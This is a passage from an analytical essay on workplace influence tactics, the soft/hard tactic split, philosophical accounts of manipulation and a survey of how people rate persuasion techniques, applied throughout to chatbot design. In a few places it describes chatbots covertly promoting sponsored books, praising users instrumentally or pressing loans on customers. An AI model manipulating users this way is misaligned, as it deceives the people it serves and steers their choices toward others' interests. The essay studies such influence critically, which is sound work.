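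A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies, is a better test than any one of them. Lee, Han and colleagues (2017), in *How do I get my way?*, combined 49 independent samples with 8,987 people in total. They separated outcomes to do with the task from outcomes to do with the relationship between source and target. For both kinds, they found positive relationships with six tactics:

- rational persuasion
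- inspirational appeals
- apprising
- collaboration
- ingratiation
- consultation

Pressure was negatively related to both kinds of outcome. Exchange, personal appeals, legitimating and coalition tactics showed no clear benefit or harm.

All six helpful tactics are soft and the one harmful tactic is hard, which seems to support the split well. But the other four of the eleven tactics have no clear effect either way, and two of them, legitimating and coalition, contribute most to the hard factor in Mullaney's analysis. A chatbot with a high hard score might therefore be using tactics that don't clearly help or harm.

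Lee and colleagues also checked whether the results depended on the direction of influence, the questionnaire, the setting, whether people used one tactic or several, and whether the ratings of tactics and outcomes came from separate sources. Rational persuasion was the only tactic that stayed positively related to both kinds of outcome throughout, so the benefits of the other soft tactics are less dependable.

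An earlier meta-analysis by Higgins, Judge and Ferris (2003) also linked reasoning with better results at work. It belongs to a line of research that measures success by longer-term results such as performance ratings, salary and promotion, rather than by agreement to a request. This difference may explain a disagreement about flattering the boss. Yukl and Tracey found that ingratiation did little to win a boss's commitment to a task, yet a 2002 review by Ferris and colleagues, as summarized by Wisecarver and colleagues, lists ingratiation towards supervisors among the tactics with the most positive outcomes. A boss may refuse a request from an employee who flatters them and still give that employee a better appraisal later. Yukl likewise considers ingratiation more useful for building a relationship over time than for getting a particular request accepted.

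### Do combinations work better?

Sources often use several tactics at once, and this generally seems to help. In 1988 Case, Dosier and colleagues found that attempts with two tactics were more successful than attempts with one, though they didn't compare different pairs. Falbe and Yukl did. According to Wisecarver and colleagues, they found that:

- a single soft tactic worked better than a single hard one
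- two soft tactics, or a soft tactic plus rational persuasion, worked better than any single tactic
- those same pairs also worked better than a combination of hard tactics

Adding a second tactic doesn't automatically help. If Priya cites the planning policy and then threatens to complain, she may do no better than with one tactic. If she explains why the old forecast failed and asks Tom how he would fix it, each tactic makes up for a weakness in the other. The explanation shows him why the work matters, and the question gives him a say in how to do it.

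*Power and Influence in Leadership* explains such results by how compatible the tactics are. Consultation and collaboration work well together because consultation brings out the target's worries and collaboration offers help with them. A threat works badly with a personal appeal because it damages the friendship that the appeal relies on. Rational persuasion is compatible with almost any other tactic.

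Yukl also describes a case where a hard tactic can make soft ones work. Giving reasons, consulting the target and offering help do little if the target doesn't share the source's aim, and some pressure may then persuade the target to look for an agreement. He recommends this only after other tactics have failed, and says research on combining tactics is very limited.

Kapoutsis (2010) points out that researchers have rarely studied soft and hard tactics in combination, and proposes that using both can improve job performance.

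### What the soft and hard factors predict

If bosses who use many soft tactics also use many hard ones, a link between hard tactics and an outcome may be due to the soft tactics. In the second study of the thesis, Mullaney separated the two by estimating what each type predicts when the other is held constant.

Only the samples of hospital physicians, Spanish police officers and MBA students had data on all nine tactics and a suitable outcome. In the table, the first two columns of figures are simple correlations. The last two are standardized regression coefficients (β), which show how the outcome relates to one factor when the other is held constant.

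| Sample and outcome | Soft, correlation | Hard, correlation | Soft, β | Hard, β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians: commitment | 0.53 | 0.25 | 0.58 | −0.09 |
| Physicians: compliance | −0.02 | 0.19 | −0.20 | 0.31 |
| Physicians: resistance | 0.07 | 0.31 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Police: commitment | 0.39 | −0.16 | 0.47 | −0.29 |
| Police: compliance | 0.30 | −0.14 | 0.37 | −0.24 |
| MBA students: commitment | 0.65 | −0.08 | 0.74 | −0.30 |
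| MBA students: working relationship | 0.84 | −0.09 | 0.98 | −0.41 |

The physicians' figures show how the adjustment works. The two factors correlated at 0.59 in that sample, so the coefficient for hard influence and resistance is:

β = (0.31 − 0.07 × 0.59) / (1 − 0.59²) ≈ 0.41

Soft influence predicted commitment in all three samples, which makes this the firmest result. The evidence that hard influence predicts resistance is much weaker. It comes from one sample of 125 physicians, who answered a single question about resistance, and the two factors together explained only 12% of the variation in their answers.

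Hard influence wasn't reliably associated with low commitment either. Among the physicians, managers who used more hard tactics got somewhat more commitment (0.25), apparently because they also used more soft ones. Mullaney warns that the larger negative coefficients in the last column probably result from the overlap between the factors and so aren't good evidence of harm.

Compliance followed no clear pattern. Hard influence predicted it among the physicians, and soft influence predicted it among the police. Mullaney had expected both kinds to produce compliance, reasoning that people would stop using a tactic that never got them even compliance. The results may also depend on conditions that nobody measured, such as how clear the task was.

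Soft influence and the working relationship correlated at 0.84, so they share about 71% of their variation. This overlap is so large that the subordinates' liking for the boss probably raised both ratings.

In the third study, Mullaney tested whether individual tactics predicted anything beyond the score for their group. Most added little, with three main exceptions:

- Rational persuasion explained a further 5% of the variation in commitment among the physicians and 8% among the police. It went with more commitment than its place in the soft group would suggest.
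- Pressure did worse than the hard score predicted. It explained a further 8% of the variation in the MBA students' working relationships, and 3% to 4% of the variation in the police officers' compliance and commitment.
- Exchange went with less commitment and more compliance among the physicians than the soft score predicted.

The result for exchange makes sense, because if Priya takes Tom's client calls in return for the forecast, he owes her only the forecast. Yukl also expects rewards to produce compliance more often than commitment. This is another reason to doubt the 42% commitment for exchange in the textbook's table.

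A high soft score that comes mostly from reasons therefore probably goes with more commitment than one that comes mostly from favours.

### Is it about freedom?

The usual explanation for the difference is that people dislike losing their freedom to choose. In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed a theory of this reaction, which he called reactance. When people believe someone is threatening a freedom they thought they had, they feel driven to restore it. They may do the opposite of what the other person wants, or find the forbidden option more attractive. If Priya tells Tom that he has no choice about the forecast, he may refuse a task he would otherwise have accepted.

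Mullaney gives a similar account of why hard tactics should produce resistance. Subordinates usually can't match their boss's authority, so resisting is the main way left to protect their independence. They will resist in whatever way is easiest, such as by delaying or working half-heartedly. Soft tactics should produce commitment because they leave subordinates free to adopt a request's purpose as their own without feeling that they have given in.

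Experiments give this account some support. In Kelman's comic book study, the students with more freedom changed their minds more. Studies of goal-setting at work are harder to interpret. As Mullaney recounts, people who help set their own goals perform better than people who are given a goal in a few curt words, but no better than people who are given a goal with a reason.

That last group had no more say than the people with the curt instruction. Mullaney argues that giving a reason still respects the target's independence, and so counts as soft influence. A reason may also help people do the work well by telling them why it matters, however free they feel. Both explanations predict that giving reasons works, so the experiment can't distinguish between them.

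Trust may matter as much as freedom. Wisecarver and colleagues report that Furst and Cable (2008) found employees who had a poor relationship with their manager more likely to resist sanctions, appeals to legitimacy and ingratiation. Reactance doesn't easily explain the resistance to ingratiation, because a compliment takes away no options. A more natural explanation is that employees who distrust a manager suspect the motive behind the praise. A user who suspects that a shopping assistant works on commission may react to its compliments in the same way.

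People also sometimes accept a loss of freedom. In an emergency, subordinates tend to read a firm order as a sign of expertise, according to *Power and Influence in Leadership*. If the building is on fire, Tom would rather be told to get out than be asked how he would evacuate it.

### Other ways to get the same pattern

Most of the evidence is correlational, so the order in which people use tactics could produce much of the difference in success between soft and hard ones. People tend to start with easy tactics and save pressure for those who have already refused. Suppose Priya gives reasons for 100 requests, and her colleagues agree to 60. She then applies pressure over the other 40 and gets her way in 16. Her success rate is 60% with reasons and 40% with pressure. But she used pressure only where reasons had already failed, so the comparison doesn't show that reasons would have worked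 better in those 40 cases.

Over a whole working relationship, too, a manager may consult an employee who cares about the work and keep checking on one who doesn't. Consultation will then be correlated with commitment even if it has no effect.

In many of these studies, including the incident study, the same person reported both the tactic and the outcome, so someone who resented a request may have remembered a reminder as a demand.

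Researchers can avoid these problems by running experiments, in which they decide who receives which tactic. Open Education Alberta describes a 2006 experiment in which identical résumés got higher ratings when they came with an ingratiating cover letter. The letter was the only difference, so the flattery must have caused the higher ratings. Experiments like this can show that one soft tactic works, but showing that soft tactics work better than hard ones requires comparing both under the same conditions.

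It is also unclear how well the findings apply to other settings. Wisecarver and colleagues note that most of the research studied civilian company employees and people from Western cultures. Expectations about proper behaviour may differ elsewhere. For instance, Yukl writes that Western companies expect managers to influence their subordinates without outside help, so a manager who brings in allies may look weak.

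The direction of influence also matters. A chatbot that advises customers most closely matches outward influence, in which managers try to influence people outside their organization. Researchers have studied this much less than influence inside organizations. *Managers' outward influence tactics and their consequences* (1999), an exploratory study, analysed 117 successful and unsuccessful attempts by managers. As in other directions, they most often presented facts and data rationally. But the people they dealt with could usually tell that the managers represented their organizations, whereas a chatbot's user may not know who benefits from its advice.

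### Effective and legitimate are different things

A soft tactic can win commitment precisely because the person doesn't notice its aim. Someone who works hard at a request may therefore not have freely accepted it, so their commitment doesn't show that the tactic was acceptable.

In the résumé experiment, for example, the flattering letters improved the ratings without making the applicants any better qualified. A manager who hired one of them might be sincerely enthusiastic, and a study of outcomes would count the flattery as a success.

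Even a tactic that looks like reasoning can work this way. Open Education Alberta describes an experiment in which someone asked to go to the front of a queue for a copy machine. When the person gave no reason, 63% of those in the queue agreed. When the person added "because I have copies to make", more than 90% did. Everybody in the queue had copies to make, so the reason gave them no grounds for letting this person go first. A coder following Yukl's list would probably still label it a weak form of rational persuasion.

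A tactic's success often depends on what the target believes about the source, whether or not that belief is true. *Power and Influence in Leadership* gives the example of well-dressed con artists who borrow valuable things from people who expect them to become important customers. The false prospect of future business works as well as a real one until that business is due. Similarly, Yukl writes that ingratiation makes people more willing to consider a request when the ingratiation seems sincere. Skilful false praise can seem sincere too.

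A target's knowledge of the tactic can also change the result. Wisecarver and colleagues cite research on what consumers know about persuasion, and conclude that people are harder to influence when they know more about the strategies in use, especially if they don't want to do what the source is asking. A source who hides the strategy may therefore get more commitment than one who is open about it, in which case a ranking by outcome would place the hidden version higher.

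The same applies to the chatbots that promoted sponsored books in the experiments by Salvi and colleagues. A team that judged them by how many users chose and kept a sponsored book would rate them as excellent advisers. To find out whether the influence was legitimate, the team would need to know what the chatbots had concealed and whether users would have made the same choice had they known.

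## Is a soft tactic legitimate and a hard one manipulative?

Whether a tactic is soft or hard doesn't determine whether it is legitimate or manipulative, because a source can lie with a soft tactic and be honest with a hard one. There is still a serious argument that hard tactics are the manipulative ones, and some philosophers accept part of it. "Legitimate" here means that the target has no good complaint about how the source influenced them. Yukl's "legitimating" doesn't imply that judgement, since it is just the name for the tactic of citing rules or precedent.

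### The argument for the split

People should be free to turn down a request. The communication researcher Daniel O'Keefe's definition of persuasion requires that the target have "some measure of freedom", and Muir and colleagues, who quote him, find the same assumption in most approaches to persuasion. Hard tactics narrow that freedom by definition, so if legitimate influence has to respect it, they need a justification that soft tactics don't.

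Some philosophers also count pressure as manipulation when it is too weak to be coercion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from a 1986 book on informed consent by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King. A doctor makes clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient doubts that the drug is the best course but feels intimidated, and takes it to stay on good terms with the doctor. Faden and her colleagues call this manipulation. The patient could have refused, but the doctor's authority made refusing awkward, much as a boss's authority makes it awkward to refuse a task the boss keeps checking on.

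Joel Feinberg ordered ways of getting people to act by how much force they involve, on a spectrum from simple requests through enticement, persuasion and manipulation to coercion and outright compulsion. His order is close to Tepper and Schriesheim's ranking of workplace tactics by strength, which also puts offers below reasons and threats at the top. If manipulation is a matter of force, a coder might hope to find it by measuring how hard a tactic is.

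People also commonly describe nagging and peer pressure as manipulation. On Yukl's list, nagging would count as pressure and peer pressure often as coalition. Respondents in Muir and colleagues' survey saw manipulative and coercive techniques as more overt than persuasive ones.

However, this argument doesn't establish that soft tactics are legitimate and hard ones manipulative. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write about manipulative pressure think that manipulation takes other forms as well. So even if every hard tactic were manipulative, a soft one could be too. And on Feinberg's spectrum, the hardest tactics are coercion rather than manipulation.

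### Three tests for manipulation

In Robert Noggle's 1996 version of the trickery account, a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. A belief falls short if it is false, an emotion if it doesn't suit the situation, and attention if it dwells on something that matters less to the choice. The account explains why Iago is clearly a manipulator, since he leads Othello into false beliefs, unfounded suspicion and irrational jealousy. A coder applying it could ask whether a tactic induces a faulty belief, desire or emotion.

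Supporters of this account disagree about whose standards count. Noggle argued in 1996 that the manipulator must regard the belief or emotion as faulty, while Jason Hanna argues that it must really be faulty. If Priya sincerely but wrongly thinks that Tom makes excellent spreadsheets, her praise could be manipulation only on Hanna's version.

His version is also easier to apply to a language model, because it is hard to establish what a model thinks of a spreadsheet. Michael Klenk offers another way around the problem. He describes manipulators as negligent because they don't care whether their method reveals good reasons to the target. A company that trained its chatbot to praise every user, whether or not they deserved it, might meet this description without intending to deceive anyone.

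Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which the target doesn't notice and couldn't easily notice. As Muir and colleagues summarize it, the influence also targets a weakness in how people decide. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions evidence that surgeons can make an operation more appealing by saying that 90% of patients survive it rather than that 10% die. The patients know the figure but probably don't notice how the wording affects them.

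The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are hard to miss. A defender can reply that targets who see the pressure can weigh it like any other consideration, and that if they give in, they have either been coerced or acted on a bad reason. This reply is consistent, but it excludes some of the most familiar examples of manipulation.

On the pressure account, a tactic is manipulative if it makes refusing disadvantageous or awkward without ruling it out. Michael Kligman and Charles Culver argue that influence becomes manipulative when the source mainly wants to engineer agreement and has stopped trying to convince the target in good faith. In their view, it becomes coercion when the incentives are so strong that nobody could reasonably expect a rational person to refuse.

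This table applies the three tests to five kinds of influence.

| Tactic | Does it induce a faulty belief, desire or emotion? | Does it work unseen on a weakness? | Does it make refusing costly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingratiation (soft) | Yes, if the praise is false or inflated | Yes, if the target doesn't see what the praise is for | Rarely, though an unrequested favour can create a sense of debt |
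| Inspirational appeals (soft) | Yes, if the facts don't justify the emotion | Sometimes, for example by playing on an unnoticed wish to belong | Sometimes, if refusing would look disloyal |
| Exchange (soft or hard) | Yes, if the source can't or won't deliver | Rarely, because the target has to know about the offer | Rarely, unless the target badly needs what the source offers |
| Legitimating (hard) | Yes, if the rule doesn't exist or doesn't apply | Rarely, because the source cites the rule openly | Yes |
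| Threats (hard) | Only if the source is bluffing or exaggerating | No, because the target has to notice a threat for it to work | Yes, and a strong enough threat is coercion |

The answers about pressure match the soft and hard split fairly well, but those about hidden influence nearly reverse it, because rules and threats work openly, while praise often works better if the target doesn't think about its purpose. On the trickery account, any of the five can be manipulative, depending on the facts.

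An inspirational appeal can be legitimate or manipulative depending on the evidence behind it. In *Power and Influence in Leadership*, Yukl advises leaders to talk about the wonderful things that "will" happen after a change, rather than what "may" happen. If Priya has good evidence that a better forecast will save jobs, her confidence is reasonable. If she only hopes it will, following this advice would give Tom a false idea of the odds.

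Appealing to emotion isn't manipulative in itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that graphic warnings about smoking don't seem obviously manipulative, even when they tell people nothing new. This fits the trickery account, because smoking is dangerous and fear is a suitable response.

Joseph Raz argues that coercion interferes with a person's options, while manipulation distorts how the person reaches a decision. Sarah Buss likewise argues that manipulators usually rely on their targets to make their own choices. If they are right, the target's freedom to refuse, which is the main reason to consider a soft tactic legitimate, is no evidence against manipulation.

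Because each test misses some familiar cases, several philosophers combine them. In 1978 Joel Rudinow proposed that manipulation involves either deception or playing on a supposed weakness. The publisher's summary of Noggle's *Manipulation* (2025) groups flattery and charm offensives with nagging and emotional blackmail. Noggle now thinks that all manipulation works by inducing a mistake. In his account, a trick induces a faulty belief or emotion, and pressure leads someone to act against their own better judgement, as when a parent buys a phone just to stop the nagging. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way.

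Shlomo Cohen, by contrast, thinks no definition can cover every case, and that influence varies by degree from clearly manipulative to clearly not manipulative. None of these three approaches distinguishes manipulative from legitimate influence by whether the tactic is hard or soft.

### Four cases from one office

Suppose again that Priya wants Tom to rebuild the forecast. She could do it in any of these ways:

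| | Legitimate | Manipulative |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft** | **Sincere consultation.** She asks Tom how he would go about it, and changes her plan when he finds a problem. | **Insincere praise.** She says nobody else could do it so well, then asks. In fact she thinks his work is sloppy, and two better analysts have already refused. |
| **Hard** | **A rule that applies.** She tells him that the planning policy lets sales ask for a revision every quarter, which it does. | **A rule that doesn't exist.** She tells him the same thing, but there is no such policy. |

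Consultation belongs on the left of the table only because Priya is prepared to listen. *Power and Influence in Leadership* recommends presenting a proposal as tentative, since people raise concerns more freely when a plan still seems to be in development. That is good advice if the plan is still open. If Priya's director has already signed it off, asking Tom the same question gives him a false belief about how much say he has, and the tactic belongs on the right.

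The insincere praise puts hardly any pressure on Tom, who could thank her and say no. It is manipulative because it misleads him about what she thinks of him and why she chose him. If she meant the praise and had come to him first, her words could be the same.

The real policy narrows Tom's options, because to say no he now has to refuse a request that Priya is entitled to make. But he also learns something relevant that he may not have known. Yukl recommends verifying one's authority when the target might doubt it, and Tom can look up the policy himself. If making refusal harder were enough to count as manipulation, a colleague who mentions a legal deadline would be manipulating too.

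When the policy is invented, Tom feels the same constraint, but for a false reason. A coder would label both messages as legitimating, and therefore hard. The coder could tell them apart only by checking the company's policy documents.

Even a threat can be legitimate. Yukl considers coercion most appropriate in a workplace for deterring behavior such as theft and reckless breaches of safety rules. The chapter also describes people who resist an unethical request by threatening to resign or take legal action. If Priya used a soft tactic by asking Tom, as a friend, to falsify the forecast, and he responded with a hard one by threatening to report her, most people would side with him.

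Whether influence is manipulative and whether it is wrong overall are also separate questions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an interrogator who manipulates a captured terrorist into revealing where a bomb is, and few people would say the interrogator should have let it explode. On one common view, manipulation always counts against an action, but stronger reasons can outweigh it. Another view is that some manipulation, such as misdirection in a game, isn't wrong at all.

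### Yukl on ethical influence

Yukl writes in *Power and Influence in Leadership* that "any tactic can be used in a way that is unethical," including a soft one. He tells leaders to avoid deceptive or manipulative uses and to pursue worthwhile objectives without exploiting others for personal gain. His reasons are partly practical, because people who seem to lack integrity have less influence.

Yukl warns that ingratiation may look manipulative if it comes just before a request. Yet his own definition of the tactic includes that timing, and one of the forms he suggests is telling the target that nobody is better qualified for the task. A standard example of a soft tactic can therefore also be behaviour that he says may look manipulative.

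A tactic can look more or less manipulative than it is. Priya's sincere praise may seem calculated if she asks for the forecast in the next sentence, and false praise may seem sincere if she waits a week to ask. A coder could record this timing from a transcript, but it gives only a hint about sincerity.

In the chapter's advice on using power, Yukl says leaders should not lie or exaggerate when they rely on their expertise, should use sincere forms of ingratiation, and should not promise rewards they can't deliver. This is advice on using the tactics well, and Yukl wouldn't need to give it if the categories already excluded dishonest uses.

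### Good reasons, selected evidence

Rational persuasion seems the least open to abuse of all the soft tactics, because it works by giving reasons. But someone can manipulate with true statements and a sound argument, as Breakey (2023) argues in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*

Suppose Priya believes the forecast needs rebuilding and truthfully tells Tom that it was 12% out last quarter. She also knows that it was within 2% in each of the previous seven quarters, and that one cancelled order caused most of last quarter's error. She doesn't tell him either fact because she thinks he would wrongly conclude that the forecast is fine.

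This is what Breakey calls rational manipulation. Priya meets all five of his conditions:

- She is trying to persuade Tom of something.
- She believes it is true and that good reasons support it.
- She knows a true fact that Tom might take as important evidence against it.
- She deliberately leaves the fact out because she fears it would mislead him.
- Tom has no compelling reason to expect her to do this.

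Breakey argues that this wrongs Tom even if Priya is right about the forecast. Tom presumably wants to decide on all the evidence he would find relevant, and she has secretly made part of the decision for him. He could have looked up the earlier figures, but he had no reason to suspect anything was missing. He may also abandon his new belief, and stop trusting Priya, when he learns what she left out.

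Leaving something out isn't always manipulation. Priya would have a good defence if she had only a minute and used it for the points she thought most important, but a much weaker one if she put the earlier figures in a footnote so that Tom would miss them.

Expectations matter too. People know that salespeople and politicians argue for one side, so they can allow for it and look for information elsewhere. Cases are harder to judge when the two sides understand the conversation differently. Breakey gives the example of someone whose best friend sells cars, and who expects the friend to be frank about them. A shop's chatbot may be in a similar position. A user who sees it as part of the shop will expect a sales pitch, but one who takes it for an independent adviser won't, so the same reply could manipulate the second user and not the first.

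False evidence is a simpler case. If Priya tells Tom the old forecast was 12% out when it was only 2% out, she is deceiving him, but her tactic is still labelled rational persuasion, as was her lie about the board meeting.

### Is a deceptive argument really rational persuasion?

Someone could reply that a deceptive argument isn't rational persuasion, because Yukl's definition refers to "factual evidence" and a false figure isn't a fact. Akbulut and colleagues are more explicit, requiring open goals, relevant and trustworthy evidence, and respect for the target's autonomy. Their requirements are a sensible description of an ideal.

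But a coder who adopted it could no longer label Priya's message from its wording, and would have to check the 12% figure against the old forecast. That check would separate honest arguments from deceptive ones, and the soft label would add nothing. The codebook would also need a new category for the lie, which doesn't fit any of Yukl's other ten tactics. Some AI codebooks do include such checks. For instance, *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark for manipulation by language models, applies its category for unrealistic praise only when the model's recorded reasoning shows evidence of an instrumental purpose.

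Even the stricter definition may not exclude selective use of evidence. The 12% figure in the earlier example is true and relevant, and Priya is open about wanting a new forecast. The requirement to respect Tom's autonomy might exclude her message, but to apply it a coder would have to know what she withheld and decide whether withholding it was acceptable. The coder would then have judged whether the influence was legitimate before choosing the label that was meant to indicate it.

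### What hardness leaves out

Hardness measures how much a tactic appears to limit the target's options. It doesn't measure whether the source is telling the truth, what the source has disclosed, or whose interest the request serves.

Breakey suggests a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it can work only without the target's understanding and consent. Priya's insincere praise, a soft tactic, and her invented policy, a hard one, both fail. Her sincere question about how to rebuild the forecast passes.

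An honest threat is more complicated, because Tom would fully understand it without having consented to it. A codebook that recorded only truth and disclosure could miss what is wrong with such a threat, so hardness is still worth recording.

Whose interests a tactic serves is also a separate question. A bank's chatbot is using pressure both when it keeps urging a customer to freeze a stolen card and when it keeps urging the same customer to take out a loan. The first protects the customer, while the second may mainly help the bank. Anne Barnhill's definition of manipulation accounts for this difference by requiring that the influence is typically not, or likely not, in the target's own interest.

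But serving someone's interest doesn't make every method acceptable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back. A friend manipulates her into sticking to her decision. He may be justified overall, but it still seems that helping her honestly would have been better.

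## How do people on the receiving end judge these tactics?

When people imagine themselves as the target, they mostly rate hard tactics as worse than soft ones, but they find the purpose of many soft tactics harder to see. The most detailed evidence comes from Muir and colleagues, who compiled a new list of influence techniques and asked members of the British public to rate nearly all of them.

### A list for any kind of conversation

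The researchers wanted a list that wasn't tied to one setting, such as the office. They searched three databases of research on psychology, linguistics and computing, and drew techniques from 34 articles. They kept the 42 techniques that appeared in several kinds of conversation and grouped them into seven strategies.

| Strategy | Examples of techniques |
|---|---|
| Rapport and liking | Being friendly and helpful, flattery, personal disclosure |
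| Negotiating | Exchanging favours, promising rewards, reminding the target of a commitment |
| Appeals to emotion | Humour, telling a story, making the target feel guilty |
| Appeals to logic | Giving reasons, presenting evidence |
| Appeals to authority | Referring to a superior, citing one's own credentials |
| Social proof | Citing social norms, applying peer pressure |
| Pressure | Threats, persistence, stating contractual terms |

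To look for gaps, two members of the team labelled 495 utterances with the seven strategies. The utterances came from an online grooming chat, five negotiations, five conversations about giving to charity, and one conversation in which nobody tried to persuade anyone. The two raters agreed very closely (intraclass correlation 0.97), but this statistic compares numbers, such as how often each rater used each strategy, so they may not have given the same label to the same sentence. They also didn't test whether people can tell all 42 techniques apart.

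Rapport and liking was a common strategy, especially in the grooming chat, the only conversation where the raters found pressure. This was a single transcript, but it shows how misleading a count of soft tactics could be, because the most harmful of these conversations was also full of friendliness.

### From persuasion to coercion

In the main study, 164 people each rated 40 of the techniques. The team had dropped two, conceding an argument and withdrawing a claim, because some pilot participants didn't understand them.

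Participants imagined someone trying to get them to do something they were reluctant to do, such as hand over money, work for free or steal from their employer. They rated each technique from 1 (persuasion) through 4 (manipulation) to 7 (coercion). On separate seven-point scales, they rated how harmful the technique was, how well it would work on them, how much choice they would have, and how easily they could detect the persuader's intentions. The researchers reversed the last two scales, so a high score means little choice or well-hidden intentions.

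The table pairs some of the techniques with the closest tactics on Yukl's list. Muir and colleagues didn't make these pairings, and some are only approximate.

| Technique | Closest tactic on Yukl's list | Usual group | Persuasion (1) to coercion (7) | Lack of choice | Covertness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting logical reasons | Rational persuasion | Soft or rational | 1.92 | 3.33 | 3.54 |
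| Asking for favours | Personal appeals | Soft | 2.55 | 2.96 | 3.62 |
| Being friendly and helpful | Ingratiation | Soft | 2.96 | 2.94 | 5.06 |
| Exchanging favours | Exchange | Varies | 3.33 | 3.08 | 3.01 |
| Referring to group opinions | Coalition | Hard | 3.44 | 3.14 | 3.51 |
| Compliments, praise or flattery | Ingratiation | Soft | 3.64 | 2.65 | 4.13 |
| Reminding of commitments | Pressure (milder form) | Hard | 4.06 | 4.18 | 2.99 |
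| Persistence | Pressure | Hard | 4.17 | 3.44 | 2.34 |
| Referring to a superior | Coalition or legitimating | Hard | 4.76 | 3.96 | 3.01 |
| Stating contractual terms | Legitimating | Hard | 5.04 | 4.64 | 2.98 |
| Threats | Pressure | Hard | 6.60 | 4.31 | 1.71 |

The order largely follows the soft and hard split. The main exception is referring to group opinions, which usually counts as hard but scored slightly closer to persuasion than flattery did. Scores for pressure vary especially widely, from 4.06 for reminding someone of a commitment to 6.60 for threats, which supports giving pressure a second label for severity.

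The ratings of choice are more surprising. Participants thought a contract would leave them less choice than a threat would, and that logical reasons would leave them less choice than flattery would. The second result agrees with Tepper and Schriesheim's ranking.

Muir and colleagues report that positions on the persuasion-to-coercion scale correlated at 0.42 with harm and had no significant relationship with lack of choice or covertness. These correlations show whether participants who gave higher ratings on one scale also did so on another, but someone designing a codebook needs to compare techniques. Across the published averages for the 40 techniques, a technique's position on the scale correlates at 0.94 with harm, 0.67 with lack of choice and −0.62 with covertness.

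People thought the more coercive techniques left them less choice, but their judgements were much more closely related to harm. Expressing anger and blaming the victim scored 4.93 and 4.98, close to contractual terms, yet participants thought both would leave them more choice than logical reasons would. A measure of hardness based only on the freedom to refuse would miss what people disliked about these techniques.

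### Friendly techniques with hidden aims

People rated being friendly and helpful as the most covert technique (5.06), followed by humour (4.75) and personal disclosure (4.59). They rated threats as the least covert (1.71). The researchers had expected people to see manipulative and coercive techniques as the most covert, as many definitions of manipulation would suggest. Arguing a case was also mild, at 2.53 on the persuasion-to-coercion scale, but it scored only 2.86 on covertness.

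Friendliness also scored highest for effectiveness, at 4.23. Muir and colleagues warn that techniques like this could get past people's defences and make later techniques more dangerous. In a romance scam, for example, the scammer uses friendliness, jokes and personal stories to build a relationship, then uses that relationship to extort money.

If manipulation is hidden influence, as one account holds, then friendliness with a concealed aim is a better example of it than an open threat. Participants nevertheless placed friendliness closer to persuasion. They were rating friendliness in general, and most friendliness conceals nothing important, so the result doesn't refute the account. But it suggests that a team can't find hidden influence just by asking users which messages felt manipulative.

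The researchers still recommend studying how recipients perceive chatbots, partly because a language model has no human intentions to go by.

### Guilt and debt

Several techniques near the middle of the scale have no category on Yukl's list. One is making someone feel guilty, which scored 4.49. If Priya tells Tom that the whole team will have to work the weekend because of him, one coder might code this as pressure and another as a personal appeal. A codebook could add guilt as a separate category.

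Making someone feel indebted scored 4.86, about a point and a half above exchanging favours. The workplace lists may label both recalling a past favour and offering a new one as exchange. These ratings suggest that people see the two differently, perhaps because they can decline an offer but can't undo a favour they've already accepted.

Altercasting, or treating someone as if they already behave in the desired way, scored 3.94. For example, a chatbot might tell a user, "As someone who plans ahead, you'll want the extended warranty." A coder using only Yukl's list would probably call this ingratiation, although it also gives the user an image to live up to.

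Yukl's list includes some tactics that the newer list of 42 techniques lacks. Consultation, one of the most typical soft tactics, has no clear counterpart there, so the ratings don't cover it.

### The scale and the scenario

The scale runs from persuasion to coercion with manipulation in the middle, so participants who called a technique manipulative also had to place it halfway to coercion. The result therefore can't show that people naturally think of manipulation as a milder form of coercion.

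Two tactics can also have similar averages near 4 even though people agree much more about one than the other. Flattery averaged 3.64 with a standard deviation of 1.19, so most people put it fairly close to manipulation. Simply making a request averaged 3.52, but its standard deviation was 2.23 because people disagreed widely about where it belonged.

The rating for a simple request also shows how much the scenario matters. Asking for something isn't normally close to manipulation, but it may seem so when the request is to rob your employer. Contractual terms could likewise sound sinister from someone who wants your money or free labour, whereas Tom might not mind if Priya correctly cites the planning policy. The researchers deliberately kept the context vague to study the techniques themselves, but the scenario still had a reluctant target and a persuader who stood to gain.

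Participants predicted what they would notice and how they would respond, rather than rating a real conversation. They thought even threats would be fairly ineffective against them (2.70). Muir and colleagues point out that scammers succeed with similar techniques, so people may underestimate their own vulnerability. They also cite a meta-analysis in which perceived and actual effectiveness correlated at only 0.42.

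### Two clusters instead of three

The researchers used cluster analysis to see whether the ratings fell into natural groups. They expected to find groups that matched persuasion, manipulation and coercion, but two clusters fitted best:

| Average in each cluster | Persuasion | Manipulative-coercion |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasion-to-coercion scale | 2.71 | 5.01 |
| Harm | 2.22 | 4.89 |
| Covertness | 4.12 | 2.53 |

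The analysis grouped individual ratings, so a technique could have ratings in both clusters. Eighteen techniques had most of their ratings in the persuasion cluster and 12 had most in the manipulative-coercion cluster, while the other ten were split too evenly to assign. Flattery was clearly in the persuasion cluster, with 125 of its 157 ratings. Exchanging favours and promising rewards were among the ambiguous ten, and workplace schemes also differ on whether exchange is soft or hard.

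These clusters look like soft and hard tactics, but ratings of the freedom to refuse had little effect on how the tactics grouped. The researchers dropped a combined score for effectiveness and lack of choice from the first version of the analysis because it contributed almost nothing, and the clusters then became more distinct. When they entered all five ratings separately, three of the five runs produced three clusters, though these were poorly separated. The number of clusters therefore depends partly on which ratings go into the analysis.

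The counts for single techniques should also be read with some caution. About 36% of the ratings for logical reasons fell into the manipulative-coercion cluster, compared with 16% for presenting information or evidence, even though the two techniques had almost the same averages on all three scales in the final analysis.

### People who dislike being influenced

The researchers also measured trait reactance, the tendency to notice and resist attempts at influence. The 21 participants with the highest scores rated the techniques as more harmful, more covert and more effective than the 16 with the lowest scores did. The researchers had expected the high scorers to see the techniques as less covert and less effective.

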